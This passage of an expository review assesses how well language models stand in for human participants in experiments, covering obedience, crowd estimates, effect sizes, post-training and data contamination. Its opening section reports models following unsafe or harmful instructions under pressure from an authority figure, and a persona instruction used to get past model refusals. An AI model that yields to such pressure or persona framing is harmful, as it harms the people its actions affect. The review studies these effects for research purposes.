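Some recent work borrows Milgram's idea of pressure from authority but not his procedure. *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (2026) had one model agent make an unsafe request of another. Agents in the lower-status role complied more often, as one would expect of people. *Obedience to Unsafe Clinical Instructions* combined dangerous medical orders, such as overriding a do-not-resuscitate order, with pressure from authority, urgency or threats, and collected more than 10 million outputs. Neither study escalates its demands gradually, as Milgram's did.

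In *Open-source LLMs administer maximum electric shocks in a Milgram-like obedience experiment*, Pihlakas and Dagohoy (2026) kept the escalation but shortened it to 12 buttons. Scripted rules supply the experimenter's and learner's lines. The model plays the teacher, answering "PRESSED" or "REFUSE" with an optional comment, so it chooses an action in its own turn instead of narrating what a character such as Mr. Lopez does. The researchers ran 11 open-weight models 30 times each in eight versions of the experiment. The table shows how often each model pressed the last button in two versions without shutdown threats or forced button presses. One version kept the model's earlier comments in the text, and the other deleted them and kept only the actions.

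| Model | Comments kept (of 30) | Comments deleted (of 30) |
|---|---|---|
| LFM2-24B | 28 | 29 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 20 | 20 |
| Gemma 3n | 15 | 30 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 1 | 7 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 1 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0 | 18 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral Small, Kimi-K2.5, GLM-4.5-Air | 0 each | 0 each |
| All 11 models | 65 of 330 (20%) | 105 of 330 (32%) |

The paper's title is accurate but one-sided. With comments kept, three models account for 63 of the 65 runs that reached the end, and six models never did. An average "obedience rate" for language models would mostly depend on which models a researcher included. Pihlakas and Dagohoy did no significance tests, but DeepSeek's jump from 0 to 18 is too large to be noise. They hypothesise that models tend to continue a pattern of past actions, and that a record of earlier hesitation makes it easier to break off. Mr. Lopez's 20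 identical sentences fit this hypothesis.

The two gpt-oss models ignored the required answer format in about 38% to 40% of their replies when the comments stayed in. The program discarded these replies and asked again, so a model that had refused might comply on the next attempt. Pihlakas and Dagohoy think that most of these replies were refusals but have not checked. If they are right, the program discarded some of the disobedience it was supposed to count.

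MiniMax-M2.5 mostly declined to take part. With comments kept, the last button it pressed averaged 0.8 out of 12. Refusing is reassuring in a model but makes it a poor simulated participant, since all 40 of Milgram's men went to 300 volts. The refusal probably comes from post-training against harmful requests, so it is weak evidence of when a person would rebel.

Ziv Ben-Zion's group at the University of Haifa dealt with refusals differently. When a model refused because it was an AI, the researchers told it to imagine being human. In the CTech interview *The AI agents knew it was immoral, and yet they did it*, Ben-Zion says that the group ran the experiment 80 times in total on two versions of ChatGPT, a Gemini model and a Kimi model, and that 79% of the runs went to 450 volts. Afterwards the models rated the higher voltages as less moral than the lower ones.

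That instruction is a persona, and it may have raised the rate considerably. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) found that a persona sharply reduced refusals in an unrelated task about dividing points between groups. The 79% is therefore best read as how often these models continue after a researcher has used an extra instruction to overcome one kind of refusal. Milgram's prods served a similar purpose, but he counted the men who still refused. A fair comparison would also need the number of models that declined before the extra instruction.

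## Answers that are too accurate and too uniform

The last of the four studies by Aher and colleagues was about the wisdom of crowds, the finding that a group's median estimate is often closer to the truth than most individual estimates. In 1907 Francis Galton reported 787 guesses at the weight of an ox. The middle half of the guesses spanned 74 pounds, but the median was only 9 pounds off. The effect occurs because people are wrong in different directions and their errors partly cancel, so a simulation can reproduce it only if its participants make mistakes.

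### Ten questions of fact

Aher and colleagues combined their 500 surnames with "Mr.", "Ms." and the non-binary title "Mx." to get 1,500 simulated participants. The prompt said that the participant could not consult any sources and should make a best guess if unsure. Five of the ten questions came from a 2013 study in which 52 people answered them. The researchers wrote the other five, so those have no human answers for comparison.

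The table gives the median answer to each of the first five questions, with the interquartile range in brackets. The interquartile range is the width of the middle half of the answers, so a range of 0 means that at least half of the participants gave the same answer. Davinci is the largest GPT-3 base model, and the other two models are post-trained.

| Question | Truth | People | davinci | text-davinci-003 | GPT-4 |
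|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bones in an adult human | 206 | 190 (108) | 136 (346) | 206 (0) | 206 (0) |
| Melting point of aluminium, °C | 660 | 240 (532) | 435 (887) | 660 (0) | 660 (0) |
| 100 °C in Fahrenheit | 212 | 200 (195) | 100 (132) | 212 (0) | 212 (0) |
| Earth days in a year on Mars | 687 | 365 (376) | 327 (658) | 687 (0) | 687 (0) |
| Speed of sound in air, m/s | 343 | 333 (884) | 348 (365) | 343 (0) | 340 (0) |

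The median human answer was within 8% of the truth on three of the five questions. It was 64% too low on the aluminium question and 47% too low on the Mars question, where many people presumably gave the length of an Earth year.

With text-davinci-003, most simulated participants gave exactly the right answer to each of the ten questions, including the number of chromosomes in a dog (78). Aher and colleagues call this the hyper-accuracy distortion. GPT-4 rounded the speed of sound to 340 metres per second, as a person might, but most of its simulated participants gave that same figure.

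Uniform answers can also be wrong. At least half of the participants based on text-davinci-002 gave 38 as the number of chromosomes in a dog, which is the number for a cat. A mid-sized GPT-3 model gave a median answer between 4 and 8 on every question, and gave the speed of light as 8 metres per second.

### Is post-training the cause?

Aher and colleagues suspected that post-training was the cause, because it teaches models to answer truthfully. They compared four versions of the largest GPT-3 model that had presumably received increasing amounts of it. The number of questions, out of 10, with a correct median and an interquartile range of 0 rose from 0 for davinci to 4 for text-davinci-001, 6 for text-davinci-002 and 10 for text-davinci-003.

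The hypothesis predicts this, but OpenAI had not released the details of these models, so the four versions may also differ in their training text or in other ways. Post-training can't be enough on its own. The smaller GPT-3 models in the study had apparently been post-trained too, and they got nearly everything wrong, presumably because they had never learned the answers.

The base model, davinci, had learned some of the facts. Its interquartile range for the speed of light was 299,792,159, exactly 299 less than the correct figure of 299,792,458, so the upper quartile was probably the exact speed and the lower quartile 299. The median was 438,431. Its simulated participants therefore seem to have included some who knew the answer and some who had no idea, as a real crowd does. It still did not simulate people accurately, because its spread was wider than the human one on three of the five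 questions and narrower on the other two.

Aher and colleagues worry that overly accurate answers could cause problems in teaching software and fiction. They asked GPT-4 for a story about a five-year-old who estimates how long a trip to the moon would take. The girl divides 238,900 miles by 60 miles an hour, gets 3,982 hours, and converts this to 166 days. A tutoring program built on such a model might greatly overestimate what its pupils can do.

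### Telling a model to know less

Newer models have the same problem. Balog and Bakken (2026), in *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, gave models reading tests that 2,359 Norwegian pupils in grades 4 to 6 had taken. The prompt told the model to answer as a typical 10- or 11-year-old who might not always answer correctly. The pupils who served as the benchmark got 68.7% of the questions right, while GPT-5.4 got 97.4% and Gemini 3.7 Flash 98.5%. The weaker GPT-4o mini got 95.8%, so the more capable models were slightly worse at simulating the pupils.

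Balog and Bakken also compared how the scores were spread across pupils, using a measure that is 0 for identical distributions. Two halves of the real pupils differed by 0.006, while the models differed from the pupils by between 0.634 and 0.773. Random guessing gets only 38% of the questions right, but it was closer to the pupils, at 0.518, because its scores vary more than the models' do.

The word "typical" in the prompt may be part of the problem. If 69% of pupils answer a question correctly, the typical pupil answers it correctly, and a model that gives the typical answer every time will score close to 100%. The temperature of 0.7 contributes less. If a model answered a true-or-false question correctly 69% of the time at temperature 1, lowering the temperature to 0.7 would raise that only to about 76%.

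Balog and Bakken had more success when they limited what the model could use. Their program extracts a few statements from the text, to imitate a child's limited working memory, and then has the model answer from those statements alone. This narrowed the gap for several models. The method withholds information, which is easy when the answers are in a text and much harder when the model learned them in training.

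Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?*, tested whether knowledge that a persona should lack affects ratings, which have no right or wrong answers. They paired obscure real items with similar-looking invented ones, such as psyllium husk and "Psyllyer humb". The prompt told five models, from the GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.5 families, that the persona had never heard of the item. Two of the models were asked directly whether the persona knew a real item, in 96 questions each, and never answered yes. But the five models rated real items with a good record 0.32 points higher than their invented counterparts on a scale from 1 to 7.

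Real household chemicals with a bad record scored 0.57 points lower than their invented twins, so these ratings reflected facts the persona was not supposed to know. But real brands with a bad record scored 0.63 points higher than invented brands. The models may prefer names they have seen before. Lee and colleagues had no human participants, and people who have never heard of psyllium husk might also prefer it to Psyllyer humb. The gap therefore does not measure how far the simulated ratings are from human ones.

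### The "correct answer" effect

Park and colleagues found nearly identical answers across runs, even to questions that have no correct answer. They call this the "correct answer" effect, and count an answer as "correct" if at least 99% of runs give it, a threshold they acknowledge is arbitrary. The effect is why they could not analyse six of their 14 studies.

The table lists the nine answers that they tested again with the options in reverse order. The human figures come from Many Labs 2.

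| Answer | People | GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5, options reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers a film star's kiss to $50 | 51% | 100% | 100% |
| Prefers a 1% chance of the kiss to a 1% chance of $50 | 47% | 100% | 54% |
| Pushing a man in front of a trolley to save five is impermissible | 83% | 100% | 99.3% |
| Would let a supermarket use footage of them in a commercial | 54% | 99.7% | 92% |
| Would travel to another shop for a discount on a cheap item | 49% | 100% | 100% |
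| Would travel for the same discount on an expensive item | 32% | 100% | 99.8% |
| A chairman deserves "a lot of blame" for a harmful side effect | 49% | 100% | 93.7% |
| He deserves "a lot of praise" for a helpful side effect | 1–2% | 99.2% | 3.5% |
| Describes itself as strongly conservative | 23% (conservative to any degree) | 99.6% | 0% |

On the trolley question, GPT-3.5 always gave the answer that a large majority of people give. But it also always chose to travel for the discount on the expensive item, which only a third of people would do. A researcher therefore could not recover the human percentages by assuming that the model exaggerates the majority view.

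The political question had seven options, from "strongly liberal" to "strongly conservative". The model chose "strongly conservative" in 1,026 of 1,030 runs and the midpoint in the other four. With the options reversed, it chose "strongly liberal" in 1,023 runs (99.3%) and the midpoint in seven. It almost always picked the last option in both versions, so it makes no sense to treat either result as its political opinion. The praise question followed the same pattern. The other six answers stayed the same when the options were reversed, so they seem to depend on the content of the question. Option order affects other models too, which is a reason to run any such question in both orders.

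The same survey asked how relevant various concerns are to deciding what is right. GPT-3.5's self-described liberals and conservatives both gave respect for authority an average of about 3.35, compared with 1.88 for human liberals and 2.81 for human conservatives. Park and colleagues conclude that the model's moral outlook leans right. However, GPT-3.5 also rated harm and fairness at least as high as human liberals do. Park and colleagues acknowledge that the model rated all the concerns highly. A general tendency to call everything relevant would explain much of the pattern.

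"Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model" suggests that the "correct answer" effect may come from the training text, post-training, or changes that OpenAI made to the model's inputs or outputs. The researchers, working outside OpenAI, could not tell which was responsible.

### What happened in the other eight studies

GPT-3.5 matched the original finding in three of the eight studies that Park and colleagues could analyse, or 37.5%. It also matched the Many Labs 2 finding in three, though not the same three. The human participants in Many Labs 2 reproduced four of the eight original findings, one more than the model. The 95% interval for the model's rate runs from about 9% to 76% because there were only eight studies; later work tested many more.

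The individual studies are more informative than the rate:

- In the study on tempting fate, people think a teacher is more likely to call on a student who hasn't prepared. GPT-3.5 had a large effect in the opposite direction, with average ratings of 4.75 for the prepared student and 1.99 for the unprepared one.
- In a custody case, the choice is between an average parent and one with very good and very bad features. GPT-3.5 awarded custody to the second parent in 96% of runs and denied it to the same parent in 100%. In Many Labs 2 the two figures were 46% and 48%. This counts as a successful replication of the original study, which had found 64% and 55%.
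- In the study that calls people "consumers" or "individuals", the published effect sizes are 0.11 for GPT-3.5 and 0.12 for Many Labs 2, which looks like an excellent match. The averages show that people trusted "consumers" slightly less and GPT-3.5 trusted them slightly more. The model's difference was not statistically significant, and Park and colleagues correctly count the study as a failure.

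Excluding the other six studies may also have distorted the rate, and not always in the model's favour. In the trolley study, 36% of runs said it was permissible to divert the trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, and none said it was permissible to push a man into its path to save the five. People lean the same way, at 71% and 17%. Park and colleagues could not run their planned test because one of the model's percentages was zero.

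### How a small spread inflates an effect size

Uniform answers inflate Cohen's d because it divides by the spread of the answers. If two groups differ by 0.5 points and the standard deviation is 0.7, d is about 0.7. If the standard deviation is 0.05, the same difference gives d = 10.

The "less is better" study is the clearest case. The two gifts were an expensive scarf and a cheap coat that still cost more than the scarf. These are the average generosity ratings, with standard deviations in brackets:

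| | Scarf | Coat | Difference | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (Many Labs 2) | 5.50 (0.89) | 4.61 (1.34) | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| GPT-3.5 | 5.97 (0.16) | 3.99 (0.26) | 1.98 | 9.25 |

Nearly every run rated the scarf 6 and the coat 4. The model's d is twelve times the human one, mostly because the spread of its ratings is about 5.3 times smaller, and partly because the difference between its ratings of the two gifts is 2.2 times the human difference.

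A fairer comparison divides both differences by the human spread. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, use such a measure, Glass's Δ, because they cannot assume that models and people vary equally. For the gifts, it gives 1.98 / 1.14 = 1.7 for GPT-3.5, compared with 0.78 for people. For the tempting-fate study, it reduces the model's effect from −2.49 to about −1.1, which is still large and in the wrong direction.

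Large effects are common in simulations. *Homo silicus* was supposed to help researchers plan experiments with people, but an inflated d can lead them to recruit too few. By a standard rule, detecting an effect with 80% probability takes about 16 / d² people per group, which is 26 people for d = 0.78 and less than one for d = 9.25. Lin warns about this problem. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) adds that models sometimes produce significant effects where the original study found none.

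### Comparing base models with their post-trained versions

Marcel Binz and Eric Schulz, who tested GPT-3 in 2022, later organised a much larger comparison with dozens of other researchers. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, assembled Psych-201, a dataset of hundreds of experiments with 208,021 participants and about 26 million responses, all written out as text.

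Each model received the transcript of a real person's session and, instead of generating answers, assigned a probability p to each response the person made. The score for a response is −ln p, and lower is better. A model that gives the person's answer a probability of 80% scores 0.22, and one that gives it 1% scores 4.6. A model that puts nearly all its probability on one answer therefore scores very badly whenever a person chooses something else.

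The researchers could test the same model before and after post-training, a comparison that Aher and colleagues could not make. They used Qwen, Llama and Olmo, three families with published base models. The base model predicted people better in almost every pair, with average effect sizes of 0.11 for models trained to follow instructions, 0.14 for models trained to reason step by step, and 0.07 for models trained to handle images.

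These differences are small by the usual conventions, but they are consistent and have grown. For instruction-following models in the Qwen family, the gap rose from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. The base models became better at predicting people over the same period. The newest assistants are therefore not the obvious choice for a simulation, although most researchers use assistants because they are easy to prompt.

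Post-trained models predict people badly partly because post-training changes which answer they favour. Binz and colleagues counted how often a model's most likely answer was the one the person gave. This share fell after post-training, which would not have happened if post-training had only made the model more confident in the answer it already favoured. The gap between models before and after post-training was largest in experiments on reasoning and language. This fits the idea that post-training replaces common human errors with correct answers, which the researchers offer as an explanation but did not test directly.

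Post-training need not have this effect. Centaur, a language model that researchers trained further on an earlier, smaller collection of human responses, predicted people better on experiments it had not seen, with an effect size of 0.28. So the damage seems to come from developers currently training models mostly to be correct and helpful.

The study also found almost no benefit from personas. Adding a participant's age, gender, nationality, education and similar details changed the fit by between −0.02 and 0.02, even in experiments on child development, where age matters. However, the transcript already contained the person's earlier responses, which may have given the model most of the information that a short description could. A persona may matter more when a researcher simulates people from scratch, without such responses. Psych-201 measures how well a model predicts choices, so it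 does not show whether post-training caused the exact answers about aluminium.

### Less variety within social groups

Personas often describe social groups, and simulated members of a group tend to resemble each other too much. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, compared 3,200 people with four models, including GPT-4, across 16 identities defined by race, gender, age and disability. Participants answered open questions, such as what it is like to be a woman in American society or what they think about immigration. The models answered the same questions from the perspective of each identity, 100 times each.

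"Flattening" means that the models' answers vary less within a group than people's answers do. The researchers found this for nearly every model, identity and measure. For example, when they sorted the answers into five categories, the 100 answers from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 typically covered only three. This comparison is slightly biased against the models, because people classified their own answers while GPT-3.5 classified the models' answers. Measures based on the wording and meaning of the text avoid this problem and gave the same result.

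The models often wrote as if all non-binary people suffered from others ignoring their pronouns. The human participants mentioned complications. One, for example, uses both "he" and "they". Some simulated answers also resembled what outsiders write when they imagine being a member of the group. For example, when GPT-4 answered about immigration as a person with impaired vision, it mentioned not being able to see pictures of crowds at the border.

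Wang and colleagues blame flattening on the way models learn, because training rewards the most likely text. This explanation is incomplete. Suppose 60% of a group would answer yes, and the model gives "yes" a probability p. The average training loss is

−0.6 ln p − 0.4 ln(1 − p)

which is 0.67 at p = 0.6 and 1.85 at p = 0.99. Training on text therefore penalises a model for being too uniform, and the best it can do is match the real proportions. Post-training seems a more likely cause, and the researchers themselves suspect it for the two GPT models. They could not test it, because none of their four models was a base model. Even the one called "Uncensored" had received further training on example answers, though without the moralising ones.

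Raising the temperature did not make GPT-4's answers as varied in meaning as people's. At 1.4, it used more unusual phrases than people did, but only because it had started to write nonsense. Using names made the answers somewhat less like those of outsiders. For Black men and women, a name such as Darnell Pierre usually brought the answers closer to what members of the group wrote than the label "Black man" did. This gives some support to using names, as in the ultimatum game, but names cannot convey most identities, such as having impaired vision.

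A solution that needs more data is to describe individuals instead of groups. Peng and colleagues built each "digital twin" by giving a model one person's answers to more than 500 questions, then ran 19 new preregistered studies on both the people and their twins. The twins' answers still varied less than people's. Across 164 outcomes, the average correlation between a person's answer and their twin's was 0.20, compared with 0.15 when the model was given only demographic facts and 0.08 when it was given no information about the person.

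The usual accuracy score makes this result look stronger than it is. It measures how close the twin's answer is to the person's, as a share of the scale. The twins scored 0.75, but a model with no information about the person scored 0.73, because an answer near the average is fairly close to most people's answers. Random answers scored 0.63.

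## Contamination by published experiments

When simulated participants do answer like people, the match may still say little about the model's ability to predict people. The classic experiments appear in textbooks, lecture notes, blog posts and journal articles, usually with their results, and language models learn from all of these. Contamination is the presence of an experiment, or of its results, in a model's training data. The objection based on it has four steps:

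1. The study and its result are in the training text.
2. The model has learned enough of that text to reproduce the result.
3. When a researcher runs the study as a simulation, the model's answers come from what it learned about the study.
4. A match with people therefore doesn't show that the model would predict the result of a new experiment.

Hardly anyone disputes step 1 for famous studies, although outsiders can't check it because developers rarely publish their training text. Step 3 does not follow from step 2, because a model can have learned a result and still answer in some other way. Step 4 depends on step 3.

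A model can match human behaviour in at least three ways. If it rejects an offer of $1 in the ultimatum game, it may be recalling the published result that people reject such offers. It may be role-playing, recognising the kind of experiment and giving the answer expected of a participant, even if the names and amounts are new. Or it may be generalising from ordinary text, in which people often turn down insulting offers, in which case it would reject the $1 even if no economist had ever run the game.

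Predicting the results of new experiments requires generalisation. Recall is useless for this, and role-playing works only for experiments similar to known ones. The three should also respond differently to changes in an experiment. Recall should fail when the details change. Role-playing should survive new details, but it should depend on cues that this is an experiment, and it may continue after the incentives that produced the human behaviour are gone. Generalisation should need no such cues, and the model's behaviour should change with the incentives wherever people's would.

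### Measuring what a model has memorised

Gao, Burtch and colleagues (2024) chose the 11–20 game for *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates* because they thought models were unlikely to have memorised it. Each of two players requests between 11 and 20 shekels and receives that amount. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other gets 20 more shekels. The best reply to 20 is 19, the best reply to 19 is 18, and so on, so a lower request suggests more steps of reasoning. The most common request among the 108 people in the original experiment was 17.

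Gao and colleagues ran eight models 1,000 times each on the 11–20 game in early 2024. All the advanced models except GPT-3.5 tended to ask for 19 or 20. Other researchers had found that models reason at least as deeply as people in the beauty contest, a much more famous game that tests the same skill. When asked, the models could give the instructions of the classic games perfectly, but not those of the 11–20 game. This suggests that memorisation helped the models in the famous games, though the games also differ in other ways.

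Gao and colleagues print the instructions in full and discuss the human answers, so an obscure experiment may not stay obscure for long. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) ran the game on four sizes of Qwen3, a family of open models. The average distance between the model's choices and the human ones fell from about 5.7 shekels for the smallest model to about 0.6 for the largest. The largest model may reason more like a person, or it may have learned more about the game in training.

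Questionnaires allow a more direct measurement of contamination because their wording and scoring rules are fixed. Han, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, tested 21 models on four questionnaires about personality, values, moral concerns and "dark" traits such as narcissism. The table gives the average over all models and the score of GPT-5, which had the strongest signs of contamination. The last column shows what a model might score without memorising anything.

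| Test | All 21 models | GPT-5 | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write out an item, given the questionnaire's name and the item's number (similarity to the real item) | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.32 |
| Fill in the missing key word of an item | 39% | 79% | No reliable baseline |
| Say which trait an item measures (accuracy score from 0 to 1) | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.2 with five traits |
| Say how many points each answer earns (average error) | 0.44 | 0.01 | 1.6 to 1.9 |
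| Choose the answer that gives a requested score (average error) | 0.45 | 0.10 | 1.7 to 2.2 |

Han and colleagues conclude that popular questionnaires show strong contamination, but their baselines make this doubtful for the average model. In the first test, the models' attempts to write out an item were no closer to the real item than a short definition of the trait was. Models could score highly on the third test without memorisation, because anyone who understands the words can tell that being talkative belongs to extraversion. The last two tests have a similar problem. GPT-5's results on the first two tests are harder to explain without memorised wording, and newer models may well resemble GPT-5 more than the average of the 21 models.

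All of these tests measure what a model can do when asked directly, not whether it uses the scoring rules when it simply fills in the questionnaire. Han and colleagues leave that question to later research.

For ordinary papers, step 2 looks much weaker. *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* reports a 2026 memorisation test in which Claude Opus 4.7 was asked whether it recalled each of 180 papers, and then for the size of the paper's main effect. The model reported recalling 14 papers, and none of the effect sizes it gave was within a Cohen's d of 0.2 of the original. A model may have learned the direction of an effect without its size, and many replications check the direction. But recall of exact numbers is probably a problem mainly for famous experiments.

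### New wording for old experiments

Aher and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by writing new items for three of their four studies: new garden-path sentences, a submersion scenario in place of Milgram's shocks, and five new questions for the wisdom of crowds. A model can't answer a new item by recalling it, but these items kept the structure of the old ones, so they rule out recall better than they rule out role-playing.

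Horton, Filippas and Manning did something similar with the snow-shovel question, in which a shop raises its price from $15 to $20 after a storm. They ran three new versions of the simulation:

- They translated the question into ten languages, including Greek, Korean and Arabic.
- They had GPT-4 write ten alternatives with a different product, place or event. In one, a bakery raises the price of its bread before a holiday.
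- They had GPT-4 write ten "adversarial" alternatives, meant to make people answer differently.

GPT-4 answered each version as six political personas facing four price rises, ten times per variant, for 2,400 answers in each set. In both sets of alternatives, personas further to the right generally found price rises fairer, much as in the original simulation. The pattern was weaker in translation. Socialists rated the price rises 0.60 points below moderates on the four-point scale, compared with 1.44 points in the original wording. Liberals were slightly more tolerant than moderates, and conservatives were almost the same as moderates. The researchers suggest that "liberal" and "conservative" mean different things in other countries.

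Larger price rises again looked only slightly less fair, with each extra dollar lowering the rating by between 0.004 and 0.009 points.

These results show that the political pattern doesn't depend on snow shovels, but they are weaker evidence about contamination. The 1986 study did not report a political pattern, so the model could not have recalled it from there. The researchers also worried that GPT-4 had memorised texts about political labels and economic views, and the new questions change the shop but keep the labels. GPT-4 also wrote the alternatives that it then answered, including the adversarial ones, and a model may not be good at finding its own weak points. The simulation's answers are stable across versions, but nobody put the new questions to people, so it is unknown whether those answers match people's.

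In *HumanStudy-Bench*, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026) rewrote two experiments for which they had human results. One is the side-effect study, in which people blame a chairman for a harmful side effect of his decision but don't praise him for a helpful one. The other is the trust game, in which one player sends money to another, who may return some of it. They made two versions of each experiment, one with different wording and one with generic descriptions in place of names. Their score, from 0 to 1, estimates the probability that the human and simulated data support the same conclusion.

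| Experiment | Original text | Reworded | Names removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side-effect study | 0.968 | 0.924 | 0.916 |
| Trust game | 0.352 | 0.321 | 0.345 |

The scores, averaged over four models, hardly changed. Liu and colleagues then asked two of the models whether they recognised each study. DeepSeek V3.2 identified the side-effect study in every run and gpt-oss-120b in only 5% of runs, yet both reproduced the human result almost perfectly (0.998 and 0.997). DeepSeek identified the trust game in 95% of runs and gpt-oss-120b in 65%, but both reproduced its result badly (0.293 and 0.353). Recognising a study was therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for reproducing its result.

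This is good evidence that not every match depends on recognition, but it comes from two models and two studies. A model may also be influenced by a study it fails to name, just as a student may have learned that people blame the chairman without remembering who ran the study.

### Naming the experiment

Bose built the PsyAgentBench benchmark to separate these possibilities. Each experiment comes in four versions. The prompt either names the experiment (for example, by saying that the model is taking part in a replication of the Asch conformity experiment) or presents the same task as routine. The content is either the textbook material or an invented equivalent. Bose also gave the model no persona, an agreeable one or a disagreeable one. The released data contain 41,904 trials.

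In Solomon Asch's experiment, a participant says which of three lines matches a reference line, after several people working for the experimenter have all given the same wrong answer. People go along with the group on about 37% of such trials, although the right answer is obvious. In the text version, five scripted participants write the wrong answer before the model's turn. The invented version uses strings of symbols instead of lines.

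The table gives the results for gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, tested without a persona. The human figures are the summary values from the literature that Bose used for comparison.

| Measure | People | Textbook, unnamed | Textbook, named | Invented, unnamed | Invented, named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformity: follows the wrong majority | 37% | 0% | 83.3% | 0% | 39.2% |
| Anchoring: pull of an arbitrary number (0 = none, 1 = complete) | 0.49 | 0 | 0 | 0.95 | 1.01 |
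| Framing: gap in choosing the safe option, gains minus losses | 50 points | 2 points | 62 points | 2 points | 79 points |
| Sunk cost: extra willingness to continue after investing | 35 points | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Minimal groups: refuses to take part | – | 14.4% | 23.8% | 19.4% | 10.0% |

The model conformed only when the prompt named the experiment. In its written answers it sometimes gave the correct line and then said it would follow the group anyway, which looks like role-playing. Familiarity with the textbook version seems to matter too, since the conformity rate fell from 83.3% to 39.2% when the content was invented. The 39.2% is close to the human rate of 37%, but this is presumably a coincidence, given how much the rate varied between versions. Two Llama models hardly ever conformed, with or without the name.

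**Anchoring** is the tendency of people's estimates to move towards an arbitrary number shown beforehand. The number did not affect the model's estimates when the model could already answer correctly, but it almost completely determined them when the quantity was invented. Naming the experiment made little difference. Bose points out that using the number is arguably sensible when there is no other information. People usually have partial knowledge, so their estimates fall somewhere in between, but the model's did not.

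The **framing** effect, like conformity, appeared only when the name was given, but it was larger for the invented scenario than for the textbook story about a disease outbreak. If the model were recalling the textbook figure, the textbook version should have produced the larger effect. The result fits role-playing better. The model may have learned that people in such experiments choose differently when options are framed as gains or as losses, and answered accordingly.

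The sunk cost effect is the tendency to continue a failing project because of what one has already spent on it. The model never showed it, even when the prompt named the effect. The scenarios state that continuing has poor prospects and that stopping is more cost-effective, which makes the right answer rather easy to find.

In **minimal group** experiments, people are grouped by something trivial, such as which painter they prefer, yet they give more to members of their own group. The model often refused to divide points between the groups. When it did answer in the named versions, with no persona or the agreeable one, its index of favouritism was 0.22 to 0.25 for textbook groups and 0.13 to 0.15 for invented ones, compared with about 0.35 for people. These figures exclude refusals, which were more frequent in some versions than others, so the comparison between versions is unreliable.

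The clearest sign of recall appeared in the trials with personas. With the experiment named and an agreeable persona, Llama 3.3 70B followed the majority in 46.2% of trials with lines and 3.8% with symbols. A researcher who ran only the textbook version could easily have reported a replication of Asch. For gpt-oss-120b, switching from lines to symbols lowered the rate only from 96.7% to 85.8%. Part of Llama's drop may have another cause, because the Llama models made more mistakes on the symbols even without a group. The persona also "values group harmony highly", which is close to an instruction to conform.

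Naming an experiment helps a model recognise it, but the phrase "conformity experiment" also hints at what to do. Bose could separate these effects by using wrong labels, such as calling the line task an anchoring study, but has not yet run that test. If the model still followed the majority under the wrong name, the label would be acting as a general signal that an experiment is under way, whereas if it stopped, the word "conformity" would matter.

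The study has other limits. Bose is its only author, and four of the five experiments used only gpt-oss-120b. Each version of the framing experiment uses a single scenario, so the larger effect for invented content could come from that one story. The unnamed textbook versions are still informative, because most simulations don't name the experiment they copy. The model had very probably read about the Asch and framing experiments, but it showed neither effect when they weren't named.

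### Do models recognise the game?

The sharpest dispute about contamination concerns the naming game. Players meet in random pairs, and each picks a name from a list. They gain if the names match and lose if they don't. No player sees the whole group, yet human groups end up sharing one name. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli reported in 2025 that groups of language models do the same, and called this the spontaneous emergence of a social convention.

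Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, made two objections. First, the simulation's code deletes a player's other names after a match, which makes later matches on the same name more likely whatever the model does. Second, the models may have already learned about this kind of game and how it ends. To test the second objection, they gave 14 models the game's rules, ten times each, and asked whether the game resembled a known theory, what the best move was after a match, and how the game would develop. Most models called it a coordination game and said that a player should repeat the successful choice. Many also predicted that everyone would settle on one option, but less reliably.

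The test shows less than it seems to, because the prompt states that both players win points for choosing the same action and lose points for choosing different ones. A model that understands this can work out the rest without having read any research, and "coordination game" is the ordinary name for such a situation. The test also doesn't show that the models used their knowledge while playing, which is step 3 of the objection.

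The *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) adds that the models misread the situation. Asked whether they faced one opponent or a population, every model answered one opponent in all five attempts. With one opponent, a player should stick with the first name that works. In a population, this would prevent agreement because different pairs would stick with different names. The groups did agree, so the models can't have been following that strategy. The researchers also point out that no publication specifies which name should win, because the options are equivalent, and that small groups of committed players could overturn an established name.

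They accept that contamination is more serious for games whose human results are well known. In informal tests in early 2024, they asked models about the ultimatum game, and most answered that their choices were based on the published literature. A model's explanation of its choices is weak evidence of what caused them, but the researchers reported these answers while defending this kind of simulation.

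Bin Tareaf found that the order of the names could explain some of the agreement in the SILICA benchmark, which includes a naming game with 24 copies of one model and ten names. For five models, the copies agreed in every one of the first 20 interactions, always on the first name in the list, where chance would give one match in ten. Bin Tareaf at first took this as a sign that the models were retrieving a known result, but every copy had seen the names in the same order. When each copy got its own random order, the copies of all five models still settled on a shared name, but they took 75 to 129 interactions instead of 50, the fewest in which the program can detect a convention.

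Copies of one model have much the same preferences, so they can agree without negotiating and without knowing anything about the naming game. They can therefore match the human outcome without having learned it from the literature or reaching it the way people do. Knowledge of published findings doesn't explain the models' tipping points either. In human groups, a committed minority overturns the convention once it makes up between 21% and 25% of the group. Bin Tareaf could estimate the threshold for seven models, and none fell in that range.

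### Changing what pays

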